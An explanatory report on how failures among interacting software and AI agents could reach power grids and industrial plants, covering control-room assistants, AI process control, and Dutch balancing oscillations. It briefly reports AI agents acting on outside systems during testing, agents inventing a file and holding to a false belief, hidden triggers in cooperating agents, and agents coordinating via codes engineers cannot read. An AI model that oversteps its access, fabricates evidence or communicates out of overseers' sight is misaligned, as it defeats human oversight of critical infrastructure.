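# Can failures among software agents spread into power grids, industry and other physical systems?

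## What would it take for a software failure to do physical damage?

Software makes a growing share of the routine decisions in trade and industry. Programs buy and sell shares and electricity, choose when batteries charge, set prices at filling stations and reorder stock for warehouses. Many are software agents, which choose and take actions for an owner with little or no human review of each action. Some follow a single fixed rule, others use a trained model, and the newest combine a large language model with tools such as web access. Because agents operate in the same markets and on the same platforms, each one reacts to conditions the others helped create.

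In an emergent failure, a group of agents fails even though each one works as its owner intended. The usual example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that trading volume was almost eight times that of the same period the day before. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the fall but added to it by exploiting brief market imbalances. These programs were conventional algorithms, far simpler than today's AI, and the crash damaged prices without interrupting the flow of electricity, water or goods.

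The claim under test is that interacting agents can fail collectively, and that such a failure becomes catastrophic only if it reaches physical systems such as power grids, industrial plants, transport or weapons. The "only" is disputable. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, also counts it as a systemic risk when the public slowly loses trust in a welfare state whose agents pass unfair judgements on to each other. But a failure that kills many people within hours or days almost has to involve a physical system, and engineers can trace step by step how the failure reaches it.

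### From a price forecast to a flow of current

A software agent might trade energy for the owner of a grid battery that can deliver 10 megawatts for two hours. At noon the agent forecasts a price of €40 per megawatt-hour in the afternoon and €120 in the early evening, so it bids to sell 10 megawatts between seven and eight at any price above €90. The exchange accepts the bid, and the owner's scheduling system sends the site a dispatch instruction for that hour. A controller at the site passes the figure to the inverter, which converts the battery's direct current into the grid's alternating current. At seven o'clock the battery starts supplying power to the grid, even if the forecast was wrong.

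The inverter is an actuator, a device that turns a signal into a physical change. Valves, breakers and motors are also actuators. The site controller, its meters and the network between them are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Forecasting and bidding run on ordinary office and internet systems. In this example, only the dispatch instruction connects those systems to the OT.

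Once the battery starts to discharge, a meter measures its output, and the controller repeatedly compares the reading with 10 megawatts and corrects the inverter. This is closed-loop control, in which software measures a process and changes it without a person approving each step. The trading side can also form a loop if the agent monitors the price and the battery's charge and keeps revising its bids. AI agents follow the same pattern. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a language model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and plans again. A trader who has to approve every bid would interrupt the battery's loop. That approval is a firebreak, which is any device, delay, limit, human decision or legal rule that stops a digital disturbance from becoming a physical one.

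The battery's behavior affects everyone else on the grid, because the wires store almost no energy and generation has to match consumption from second to second. The grid frequency, 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, reflects this balance. When demand exceeds supply, spinning generators lose kinetic energy and slow down, which lowers the frequency. It rises when supply exceeds demand. If the rotating machines hold kinetic energy *E* and the shortfall is *P*, the frequency *f* at first falls at a rate of *fP*/2*E*. On a 50-hertz grid with 150 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, a shortfall of 1.5 gigawatts initially lowers the frequency by a quarter of a hertz per second. The system operator, which keeps the grid balanced, therefore holds reserves of generation, storage or demand that it can call on within seconds or minutes. If the reserves can't cover the shortfall in time, automatic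 relays disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest.

### Four routes across the boundary

A disturbance among agents can reach physical equipment in four ways. The agents may command the equipment directly. They may move prices or incentives that equipment responds to. Their failure may cut off a digital service that physical work depends on. Or they may feed false signals to people, who then make the damaging decision.

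A software failure can do physical damage most directly when the software controls the equipment itself. Hammond and colleagues tested a small AI example in simulation. They trained one language model on the US rule of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left, then had both choose manoeuvres in the same traffic scenes. The pair failed in 31 of 40 runs, typically by leaving no clear path for the emergency vehicle, while versions of the model without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each specialised model would have done well alongside others trained on the same rule. The experimenters chose the conflicting rules deliberately and used no real cars, but the result is an emergent failure among agents that control the steering directly. On power grids, people still stand between software and equipment. Darius and colleagues describe human operators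 in control rooms as the backbone of current practice, working with systems that collect measurements from the network and send commands back. In a 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine, intruders used the same kind of access to cut power to about 225,000 households. People planned that attack, and it did not involve agents reacting to each other.

Software agents can affect physical systems through prices and incentives, without access to a control system. The battery's agent has no password for the grid, but its legal bids move megawatts of power. Defences against intruders don't help here, because nobody has broken in. If many agents respond to the same price at the same moment, they can overshoot the imbalance that the price was meant to correct. Oscillations on the Dutch grid have made this a practical concern.

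When a digital service fails, physical work that depends on it can stop. A warehouse with intact shelves, trucks and staff may ship nothing because the ordering system is down. Dependence can also be mutual, as when telecommunications need electricity and grid operators need telecommunications to monitor and control the grid. In the Italian blackout of 2003, according to Darius and colleagues, a failure on the electricity grid spread into the communication system, and this made the cascade worse. The blackout involved no AI and began in the power grid, but it shows strong coupling, meaning that a change in one system forced a change in the other. Mathematical models of linked networks assume this kind of dependence.

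The last route to physical damage is through people, because having a person in the chain doesn't guarantee safety. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated US missile defence system wrongly engaged a British aircraft, killing both people on board. Hammond and colleagues relate that the operators had one minute to override the system, but trusted it. That error came from a single conventional system, whereas groups of AI agents can create a false signal together. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) describes an experiment in which this happened in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. An agent invented a contact list and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that a real list had existed and become corrupted. The only harm was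 the time the whole group lost trying to recover the list, although people repeatedly told them that it had never existed.

*SoK* (Thapa, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical case in which a false signal could lead to an unsafe action on a power grid. An attacker tampers with an AI assistant's sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. An operator short of time accepts it because it looks procedurally correct.

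### What makes a route dangerous

Whether a failure is too fast to stop depends on how quickly someone could step in. People can respond to a shortage of spare parts that builds over three weeks, but when a grid's frequency falls by a quarter of a hertz per second, there isn't time even for a telephone call. Hammond and colleagues argue that competition pushes owners towards agents that act faster than their overseers can. Reid and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report 2026 for a similar finding, that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents go wrong.

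The size of a disturbance depends on how many agents do the same thing at once. One 10-megawatt battery is too small to stand out from the ordinary fluctuations of a large grid. But three hundred of them switching together from full charging to full discharging would shift the power balance by 6 gigawatts, about the output of four large nuclear reactors. The agents controlling them wouldn't need to communicate, only to share a forecast or a rule. Even a crude rule would be enough, so the danger doesn't depend on sophisticated AI. AI could make this kind of herding more common, though, because a small number of companies supply the models on which a great many agents run. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this hazard "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share weaknesses and fail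 on the same inputs.

More agents do not always mean more danger. A battery that sells when electricity is expensive usually supplies the grid when power is short. Darius and colleagues include "contrarian" traders, which buy in a crash and sell in a bubble, as a stabilising force. Trouble starts when the agents' combined response is larger than the problem requires or arrives after it has passed.

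The remaining condition is that no firebreak stops the failure from spreading. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which an AI system has narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, a way to undo its actions and human approval at set points. Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses when behaviour passes a threshold, like the trading halt in 2010. Human checks can fail, as they did with the missile operators in 2003, who had a minute to use their authority but deferred to the system they were supposed to check. A firebreak works best when it relies on its own information. For example, a temperature sensor inside the battery can stop the discharge regardless of market orders.

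### Permeability, financial and physical

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, call the openness of such a boundary its "permeability". *Virtual Agent Economies* describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another. The permeability of this economy is the extent to which events inside it can influence the human economy outside, and vice versa. A sandbox economy may be designed or arise by accident. On present trends, the researchers expect an accidental and highly permeable one, which at the extreme is no different from AI agents taking part in the existing economy.

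Completely sealing off an agent economy would defeat its purpose, since agents that can buy nothing real are of little use. Tomašev and colleagues instead consider partial insulation, such as giving agents a separate currency and having humans oversee its exchange for ordinary money. They also point out that the economy's permeability results from many separate choices and that no single actor controls it.

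Tomašev and colleagues worry that a flash crash could spill over and do widespread financial harm. To do physical damage, the failure would also have to affect equipment, and a system exposed to financial harm isn't necessarily exposed to physical harm. A fall in share prices can hurt a pension fund, for example, but the fund's losses don't operate any machinery. For the battery, the financial and physical effects nearly coincide, because an accepted bid becomes a current a few hours later. The same would be true in a robotics case that Tomašev and colleagues imagine, where one agent pays another to have a robot carry out a task nearby. Their point about collective control applies to equipment too. Each battery owner decides whether a price signal may drive the inverter, but unless a regulator or system operator sets a limit, nobody decides how many megawatts in total will be switched in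 response to the same forecast.

### Scenarios and evidence

Most writing on multi-agent AI treats harm to infrastructure as a future possibility. Hammond and colleagues sort failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal get in each other's way), conflict (agents with different goals end up worse off than they needed to be) and collusion (agents cooperate when they should compete). They also list seven risk factors, including network effects and destabilising feedback. They expect AI agents to spread into energy management, transport networks and other critical infrastructure, but the blackouts they mention are examples of network failure without AI. None of their thirteen case studies shows interacting AI agents damaging infrastructure. They write that research on unstable dynamics has mostly used small abstract games and simple learning programs.

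When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the study in *New Report* in February 2025, it said that most of these dynamics "have not yet emerged". That is now partly out of date. By August 2026, Reid and colleagues could describe organisations with AI agents in production, some of them dealing with unknown counterparties on the open internet. However, their category of "infrastructure" failure covers the software, marketplaces and resources that agents share, such as identity and reputation systems, and not power stations.

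Darius and colleagues go furthest, describing a whole chain from interacting agents to a blackout. Their imagined grid has AI agents at every level, from household appliances through "virtual power plants", which pool many homes, to national control and the lines between countries. In one pattern, trading agents buy on a favourable forecast, others copy the rising price, the trade press reports the rise, and the loop continues until the price collapses. In another, agents tacitly collude to keep prices high, which would raise bills without necessarily disturbing the grid's frequency. The pattern that ends in a blackout begins when agents learn to coordinate through a private signalling code that engineers cannot read. The code works well in familiar conditions, but fails when an unfamiliar disturbance occurs or an attacker who has learned the code imitates it. Coordination then breaks down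 and failures spread through the network.

The study cites separate evidence for several links in this chain. Zhang and colleagues cut communication between grid agents by up to 30 to 40 per cent with no loss of voltage stability, so agents can evidently coordinate with limited communication. Chen and colleagues showed that hidden triggers could make cooperating agents pick the worst available action. Chang and colleagues found herding in energy markets during oil-price swings and the Covid-19 pandemic, but their finding concerns market participants in general and is not specific to AI.

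The evidence that each step would lead to the next is much weaker. The herding scenario moves from a price crash to insecure supply without estimating how many megawatts would shift, in which direction, or against what reserves. The blackout scenario requires AI agents that manage congestion and allocate reserves on the national grid, which the paper openly assumes. Its two real blackouts, the Ukrainian cyberattack and the Italian cascade, did not begin with agents reacting to each other. This approach is reasonable for an exploratory study, which aims to find risks rather than measure them. But the more uncertain steps a scenario requires, the less likely it is to happen in full. If each of five steps had an even chance of following from the one before, all five would happen about 3% of the time.

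Evidence for the chain would be records with matching times in which many agents make the same move, equipment responds, and frequency, voltage or supply then leaves its safe range, with no intruder or broken part to explain it. Such evidence is easiest to look for along the price route, because exchanges log bids and system operators log frequency second by second.

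## How closely are AI systems connected to physical equipment today?

The direct damage software can do depends on its authority over equipment, which is simplest to grade by what has to happen before an actuator moves. Software that informs shows a person the state of the equipment, and the person works out a response. Software that recommends proposes a response, but nothing moves until somebody approves it. Software that acts under supervision sends commands that go through unless somebody intervenes. Software that acts alone does so with nobody watching, or its commands take effect before anyone could stop them.

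These grades describe what a system is permitted to do, which has little to do with its intelligence. A thermostat acts alone, while a far more capable language model may only answer questions. Simple devices in power grids have long had full authority to act. As the US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) explains in *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid*, many parts of the grid divert power around a problem or trigger a protective device without waiting for a person. Giving the same kind of authority to software that learns its behaviour from data is a newer development.

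### Assistants in the control room

A grid control room can receive 1,000 alarms an hour. Kroposki cites this rate in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* to explain why NLR is building language-model tools for operators. The US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) has built an assistant, aLLarMa, for the same problem. An operator types a plain-English question, such as which alarms keep switching on and off, and gets a table of results with a language model's explanation. In March 2026 the tool was still at an early stage and mainly provided information, but EPRI had just added "basic suggested actions".

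NLR's alarm tool, SEA-IT, already recommends actions to grid operators. In Kroposki's example, measurements stop arriving from several substations, and the tool suggests restarting the data link. It then reports overloaded lines and suggests rerunning the power flow calculation. When the frequency falls, it suggests changing generator output. The operator answers yes or no to each suggestion. Restarting a data link affects only information, but approving the generator change alters what power stations produce. A related NLR system, eGridGPT, combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid on which it can test possible actions.

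NLR's *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) acknowledges that confidentiality agreements keep grid data out of AI training and that an extreme emergency may resemble nothing a model has seen. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a group of agents that recommend actions to operators. One schedules generation, and another uses weather forecasts to simulate a hurricane and find the equipment likely to fail. Because language models tend to invent plausible numbers, they only coordinate the work, and established engineering programs do the calculations. Argonne tested GridMind on standard grid models, not on a working grid.

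The fullest account of systems in live use comes from a panel at the July 2026 meeting of the IEEE Power & Energy Society in Montreal. According to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) told the audience that every day, owners across much of the western United States send it more than 500 requests to take generators out of service and about 200 for transmission equipment. Reviewing them takes around 40 hours of staff time. One AI agent now checks the next day's requests overnight, in under eight minutes, and flags anomalies. Other agents answer questions about procedures and watch for trouble with critical outages. Human reviewers still make the final decisions.

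Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the software and organised the panel. The reported gains are mostly time savings and don't measure how often the agents miss a dangerous combination of outages. When the audience asked about missed events, the panel recommended comparing AI results with those of older methods and keeping people as a second line of defence.

When CAISO's software pilot began in July 2025, the software was expected to eventually be able to trigger real-time decisions about power flow, according to Energy Central's *California is set to become the first US state to manage power*. A year later, CAISO was using it daily, but still only for advice.

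Chinese grid companies use AI to help dispatchers. *First Dispatch Model for a Megacity Grid Completes a Year in Shenzhen* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) describes a model called Lingxi that filters 20,000 to 30,000 alarm signals a day and has cut the number a dispatcher has to watch from about 750 to fewer than 50. It also checks operating tickets, the written instructions for switching equipment, in under 20 seconds, where a dispatcher needed about half an hour. In Jiaxing, near Shanghai, an assistant called Qihang detects anomalies, makes voice calls and sends out work orders automatically (China Daily, 2025). It can therefore mobilize a repair crew, though dispatchers still make the decisions.

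The most ambitious of these assistants serves a group of hydropower, wind and solar plants on the Yalong River in Sichuan, with 10 gigawatts of combined capacity. Launched in July 2026, it covers forecasting, dispatch, plant operation and electricity trading. The Chinese press called it an "AI dispatcher", but Economic Information Daily (2026) reported in *An "AI Dispatcher" for the Summer Peak* that people in the industry expect humans to keep making the key dispatch decisions for a long time. One reason, according to an expert quoted by the environmental news site Dialogue Earth, is that Chinese law cannot yet assign responsibility for errors made by such tools, so grid companies mostly use them to assist.

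Planning tools are further from the equipment, but their mistakes can last longer. China Southern Power Grid (2026) demonstrated an agent that drafts a plan for a local network in ten minutes. EPRI is experimenting with an agent that checks and updates the settings of protective relays, while an engineer approves the scope of its work. A wrong setting might go unnoticed until a fault occurs and the relay fails to isolate it.

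### The alarm failure of August 2003

An alarm system can't open a breaker, but dispatchers rely on it to know what is happening on the grid. An alarm failure contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The blackout involved no AI, and the alarm failure came from a fault in one conventional program, not from agents reacting to each other.

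The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) traces an alarm failure at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. Shortly after 14:14, the company's alarm program stalled while processing a single alarm. New data piled up until it overflowed the program's memory. The server running the program failed at 14:41, and the stalled program moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Automatic messages alerted the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff didn't ask the control room whether they were working.

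For more than an hour, nobody in the control room realised that the alarms had failed. Most of the control system still collected accurate measurements and could operate equipment, so the operators could have responded if they had known where to look. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the operator had received no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, each adding load to the rest. The uncontrolled cascade began shortly after 16:05.

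The regional coordinator should have been able to warn FirstEnergy, but an analyst there had switched off the automatic trigger of a program that estimates the state of the grid, fixed a fault in its data, and gone to lunch without switching the trigger back on. Further data problems kept the program from working properly for most of the afternoon.

The Task Force counted the computer failures and the power lines' contacts with trees as the most important causes. When the alarm program failed, the operators lost the time in which they could have reduced the load on the remaining lines, by cutting off some customers if necessary. The program's failure did not cause the lines to touch the trees.

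People are a weaker second line of defence than the Montreal panel's answer implies, because they may discount information that conflicts with their screens. FirstEnergy's operators received warnings by telephone but discounted them because the screens showed nothing wrong. An AI filter's failure could be harder to notice. A simple monitor can detect that a program has stopped, though FirstEnergy's system lacked one. Such a monitor would not catch a filter that ranks a serious alarm as trivial, because the filter keeps running. A dispatcher who sees 50 signals instead of 750 also has no obvious reason to suspect that a serious one is missing.

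### Software that moves valves and switches

AI has controlled some physical equipment directly since at least 2018. Two years earlier, Google and its AI company DeepMind had built a system that recommended ways to save energy in cooling data centres. Operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out and asked whether the same savings were possible without that work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and sent back the best settings that met its safety limits. A local control system checked the settings again before applying them. Staff supervised the AI and could switch it off at any time. It cut the energy used for cooling by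 about 30% on average, even though the engineers had restricted it to a narrow range of settings for safety.

Chemical plants came next, in early 2022, when the Japanese automation company Yokogawa let an AI controller run part of a distillation column at a plant owned by the chemicals company JSR. The column separated two substances with similar boiling points, and changes in the weather upset it so easily that operators had been setting the valves by hand. The controller learned on a simulator through reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the controller ran the process for 35 days with staff only monitoring, and that the products met the required standard. The plant's existing interlocks and emergency shutdown system stayed in place. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted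 the controller. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the controller operates two valves and has become a normal part of the plant's work.

More recently, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process uses a chemical solvent to strip corrosive and toxic gases from raw natural gas. In early results, solvent and steam use fell by 10% to 15%, though the companies were still evaluating the system. Operators intervene less than before but remain present, so the agents are better described as supervised than as autonomous, the term Yokogawa uses.

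At Fadhili, each agent's adjustments can change the conditions another agent faces, which is the basic requirement for an emergent failure. However, one company designed all the agents and trained them on a simulator of that plant, whereas agents in a market have different owners and nobody tests them together beforehand. A failure at Fadhili would also have no obvious way to spread to other plants unless they used similar controllers and responded to the same outside signal.

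Direct control is rarer on power grids. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, found that utilities are still cautious about fully autonomous control. The study puts such control in its highest category of potential consequences because false measurements could make the software disconnect parts of the grid needlessly. It cites Entergy Louisiana as a successful case of closed-loop control. The utility's AI uses smart-meter data to identify transformers close to failure and has reportedly prevented 536 outages. But some of that benefit comes from crews who replace the transformers, so the figure doesn't measure how much switching the software does by itself.

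A pilot in Xinchang County, in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, goes further by letting an AI agent command generators and power lines directly. On a hot June day, solar panels produced so much electricity that power began flowing backwards through the local network. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that the agent instantly ordered hydropower units to stop and changed how five lines operated, which ended the reverse flow. The lines were part of a county network, at 35 kilovolts or less, so a mistake there would affect far fewer people than one on a national transmission line.

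In Shenzhen, Lingxi now does more than filter alarms. Since early 2026 it has helped with "self-healing", in which the local network isolates a fault and restores power by other paths. This takes an average of 1.5 minutes, which leaves a dispatcher little time to consider each step. When Lingxi forecasts an overload, it prompts the city's virtual power plant centre to request help from the companies that pool small devices into virtual power plants. These companies then adjust car chargers, air conditioning in buildings and batteries.

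Language models have begun to schedule the use of physical equipment. *AI helps boost energy sector's smart shift* (2026), from CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, describes a factory manager who typed a request to give urgent orders priority the next afternoon and charge the batteries when power was cheap in the morning. An AI agent produced a complete schedule within seconds. The manager wrote no rules and may have known little about how the agent translated the request into operating times and power levels.

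Outside plants and grids, some software already acts alone, including programs that bid for batteries and those that steer driverless cars and warehouse robots.

### Forecasts and counts

Forecasts of AI use in control rooms are easier to find than counts of actual use. *From Generative to Agentic* (Wang, 2026), a presentation by Amazon's cloud division at an industry meeting in June 2026, cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of power and utility control rooms would adopt AI by 2027. Amazon sells AI services to utilities. The 40% figure doesn't distinguish between an assistant that explains alarms and software that opens breakers. In Amazon's design for a control room "co-operator", a person assesses the recommendations and makes the decisions.

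Surveys of expectations have the same limitation. In a 2021 Yokogawa survey of 534 decision-makers at manufacturing companies, 42% expected AI to have a significant effect on industrial autonomy within three years. Their answers measure optimism among possible customers. Purchasing plans are better evidence of adoption, but they can change. Li's *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout* reports that State Grid, China's largest grid company, planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for work such as inspecting equipment and repairing live lines.

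China's virtual power plants had a maximum adjustable capacity of 20.4 gigawatts at the end of June 2026, according to a National Energy Administration figure reported in Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026). That is about 1.3% of the record demand of 1,551 gigawatts that China reached two weeks later. The figure overstates the reach of AI because it includes any capacity that conventional programs or people control. At the Chengdu charging station that Xinhua visited, a supervisor said AI scheduling would begin once the chargers joined a virtual power plant.

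Stewart and colleagues give their clearest adoption figure for customer service, where a chatbot at Octopus Energy, a British supplier, handles 44% of customer inquiries. For grid control, they list commercial products but don't say how many utilities have installed them or what the software may change.

### The dispute over pace

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly through safety-critical work. A model can improve in months, but organisations need much longer to test it, change their procedures and decide who answers for its mistakes. They cite a sepsis-prediction tool that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but, in hospitals, missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. On this view, operators will give AI more authority in control rooms only after years of experience,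 and failures will slow them down.

Other pressures speed up adoption, including a shortage of skilled staff. JSR's head of production technology said the 2022 trial was partly a response to the ageing of the workers who keep plants safe and the lack of people to replace them. Stewart and colleagues describe vendors racing to add AI to their products, and expect the pressure to cut costs and improve reliability to outweigh the risks for some utilities. Small utilities may adopt AI first because they face less regulation and usually buy finished products. The AI may therefore arrive as part of a software package that they have little power to alter. Stewart and colleagues also argue that refusing AI carries risks, such as slower detection of faults that could start wildfires.

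The evidence so far is mixed on how quickly AI systems will gain control of physical equipment. CAISO's assistant went from pilot to daily use in about a year, but it cannot operate equipment. Google took two years to move from recommendations to direct control of cooling. Yokogawa and its research partner developed their algorithm in 2018, tried it on a working plant in 2022 and saw it formally adopted in 2023 to control two valves. Each of these steps took five years or less, which suggests that the spread may not take decades. But companies publicise their successes, so a trial that an operator quietly abandoned would not appear among these examples. Cooling systems and single distillation columns are also easier to isolate than a transmission grid, where an error can affect every connected customer.

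A survey could help settle the matter by returning to the same control rooms and plants each year and recording what every AI system is allowed to do and how much equipment it can control, in megawatts or in valves. It would also cover systems that owners had restricted or removed. Asking utilities only whether they "use AI" wouldn't be enough, since both sides expect the answer to be yes. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most systems would still have the same authority several years after installation. If staffing and cost pressures prevail, many would go from recommending actions to taking them within two or three years, as Google's did.

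Approval logs would be just as informative, because they would show how often operators reject recommendations and how quickly they decide. An operator who rejects one recommendation in ten after checking it is exercising real control. But if operators approve 99 out of 100 within a few seconds, the software is in practice already acting under supervision, even if its official role is only to make recommendations.

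Even a thorough survey would find only the connections that owners know about. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had acted on outside computer systems during testing, so connections can exist without anyone having planned them.

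## Can trading algorithms unsettle the grid they trade on?

On European grids, the imbalance price can prompt trading programs to move power at short notice. Market participants pay or receive this price when they deviate from their declared schedules.

Companies that trade electricity declare in advance how much power their plants, batteries and customers will feed into the grid or draw from it in each 15-minute period. Afterwards the system operator compares these schedules with meter readings and settles the differences at an imbalance price, which it bases mainly on the cost of the reserves it used in that period. If the grid ran short, the price is usually high. A company that delivered less than it promised pays that price for the missing energy, and one that delivered more is paid that price for the extra. If the grid had too much power, the price drops, sometimes below zero, and companies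 gain by feeding in less or drawing more than they scheduled.

Suppose a 10-megawatt battery is scheduled to stay idle, but its trading program detects that the grid is short of power and the imbalance price is €300 per megawatt-hour. The battery then discharges at full power for the whole 15-minute period, although nobody has ordered the energy or accepted a bid for it. It delivers 2.5 megawatt-hours and earns €750, less the cost of recharging.

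Deviating from schedule to earn money by correcting the grid's imbalance is called passive balancing. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026) found that companies do it even where the rules forbid it, because the price makes it profitable. It also lets cheap, flexible equipment that can't take part in the reserve markets help balance the grid, often before the operator has to activate something more expensive. Belgium and the Netherlands encourage the practice by publishing data on the grid's balance within minutes. Without such data, only large companies with good forecasts could take part.

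### How the signal turns against itself

Trading algorithms can overshoot because the published data they act on are out of date. Suppose the grid is short by 300 megawatts, and the high price prompts 1,000 megawatts of batteries to start discharging. If each battery raises its output by 20% of its capacity per minute, together they add 200 megawatts a minute and close the gap in a minute and a half. But if the data arrive two minutes late, the batteries keep raising their output for three and a half minutes, by which time they are supplying 700 megawatts and the grid has a surplus of 400. The operator calls on reserves to absorb the surplus, the price falls, and the batteries switch to charging. They then overshoot in the other direction and leave the grid short again.

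Faster batteries would overshoot further. If they could reach full output in 15 seconds, they would deliver all 1,000 megawatts before any program received the correction, leaving a surplus of 700 megawatts. A five-minute delay would have the same result with the slower batteries. A longer delay reduces the overshoot only if it leads some owners to stop reacting. The overshoot is an emergent failure in all of these cases.

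### The Dutch oscillations

TenneT, the Dutch system operator, publishes a "balance delta", which shows how much reserve power it is using and at what price. The figures are one-minute snapshots, but TenneT settles payments on results for every four seconds. Programs that follow the balance delta therefore use coarser and older data than the data that determines their earnings.

In November 2024 TenneT reported persistent oscillations of up to 1 gigawatt in the reserves it was calling on, and blamed very large and fast reactions to the published data. Lips and Lens (2025) quote its warning in *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* that the oscillations "pose a risk to the system stability of the entire continent".

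Some of the evidence is in a rule change that Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch grid operators, proposed to the country's energy regulator, ACM, in March 2025. One graph shows the national balance swinging by about 1 gigawatt between eight and ten in the morning, and readings below it show four large sites switching on and off very quickly during the same two hours. The operators thought weather was unlikely to explain such simultaneous switching. They also found that the typical difference between the imbalance in each minute and its 15-minute average grew from about 40 megawatts in late 2023 to 60 in the summer of 2024.

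These records contain most of the evidence needed to show that a disturbance reached physical equipment through a price. Several sites made the same move at the same time, and the national balance swung with them. The operators reported an effect on Europe's grid frequency, though not an emergency. The evidence is weakest on attribution, since trade associations pointed out that nobody had established which companies were causing the oscillations. The operators did not identify the software at the four sites, so AI may have played no part.

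On 3 December 2024, TenneT began delaying the data by five minutes instead of two. It also enlarged its reserves and redesigned the controller that activates them automatically. By February 2025 the oscillations had eased a little, but they were still larger than TenneT could manage well.

The proposal to ACM would limit how fast a unit reacting to the balance delta could change its output, to 20% of its capacity per minute, or 100 megawatts per minute if its capacity exceeded 500 megawatts. Units that couldn't keep to the limit would have to stop reacting. A battery would need at least five minutes to go from idle to full power, which matches the minimum speed TenneT requires of its own automatic reserves. When batteries react faster than those reserves, the reserves are still correcting the old imbalance after it has reversed, which adds to the next swing. Dutch rules already required many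 newer power stations to have a speed limiter, but didn't require their owners to switch it on.

Two trade associations, Energie-Nederland and Energy Storage NL, agreed that the oscillations needed a remedy but advised against this limit because they doubted that anyone could enforce it. It would not apply to a company correcting its own imbalance, and an inspector who sees a battery ramp quickly can't easily tell why. They also expected the limit to lose its effect as storage grows. They estimated the oscillations at 1 to 1.5 gigawatts within a few minutes. At 20% per minute, 2.5 gigawatts of batteries can shift 1.5 gigawatts in three minutes, so the problem could return even if every battery obeyed the rule. TenneT replied that the limit would still be needed, because a market that reacts faster than the reserves amplifies the swings.

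The associations preferred to give traders better information. TenneT accepted that companies able to see the balance in real time would hold back before they overshot, but it feared that some would use the same data to push the grid the wrong way on purpose, at other companies' expense. It also didn't want to stop publishing the data, because it would then have to buy more balancing energy and lose help that had kept costs low for years.

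### A game with two batteries

Lips and Lens, engineers at the University of Stuttgart, studied why sensible companies would overshoot. In their model, a power station fails and leaves the grid 200 megawatts short. Two companies can each supply 150 megawatts for passive balancing, for example from a battery. If one reacts, the shortage falls to 50 megawatts, but if both react, the grid has a surplus of 100 megawatts. A company gains *g* if it reacts alone, loses *l* if both react, and gets nothing if it stays out.

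Two outcomes are stable and good for the grid. In each, one company reacts and the other stays out, and neither would do better by changing its mind. But both companies would rather be the one that reacts, and they have no way to agree on whose turn it is. They may end up choosing at random. Suppose the other company reacts with probability *p*. Reacting then earns, on average,

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*.

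A company should always react if this value is above zero and never react if it is below zero. It is willing to choose at random only when the value is zero, which happens when *p* = *g*/(*g* + *l*). The same reasoning applies to both companies, so the probability that both react is *p*².

The table shows the results under German price rules. Gains and losses are on a common scale, and a ramp of 400% per minute means a battery reaches full power in 15 seconds.

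| Minutes from outage to reaction | Ramp, % of capacity per minute | Gain if alone (*g*) | Loss if both react (*l*) | Chance that each reacts | Chance of overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 14% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 22% |
| 5 | 400 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 38% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 45% |
| 10 | 400 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 49% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 50% |

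In the last row, each company reacts with probability 0.71, so both react in about half of all games and exactly one reacts in 41% of them. The companies make no profit on average, because staying out earns nothing and, at the equilibrium, reacting earns the same on average.

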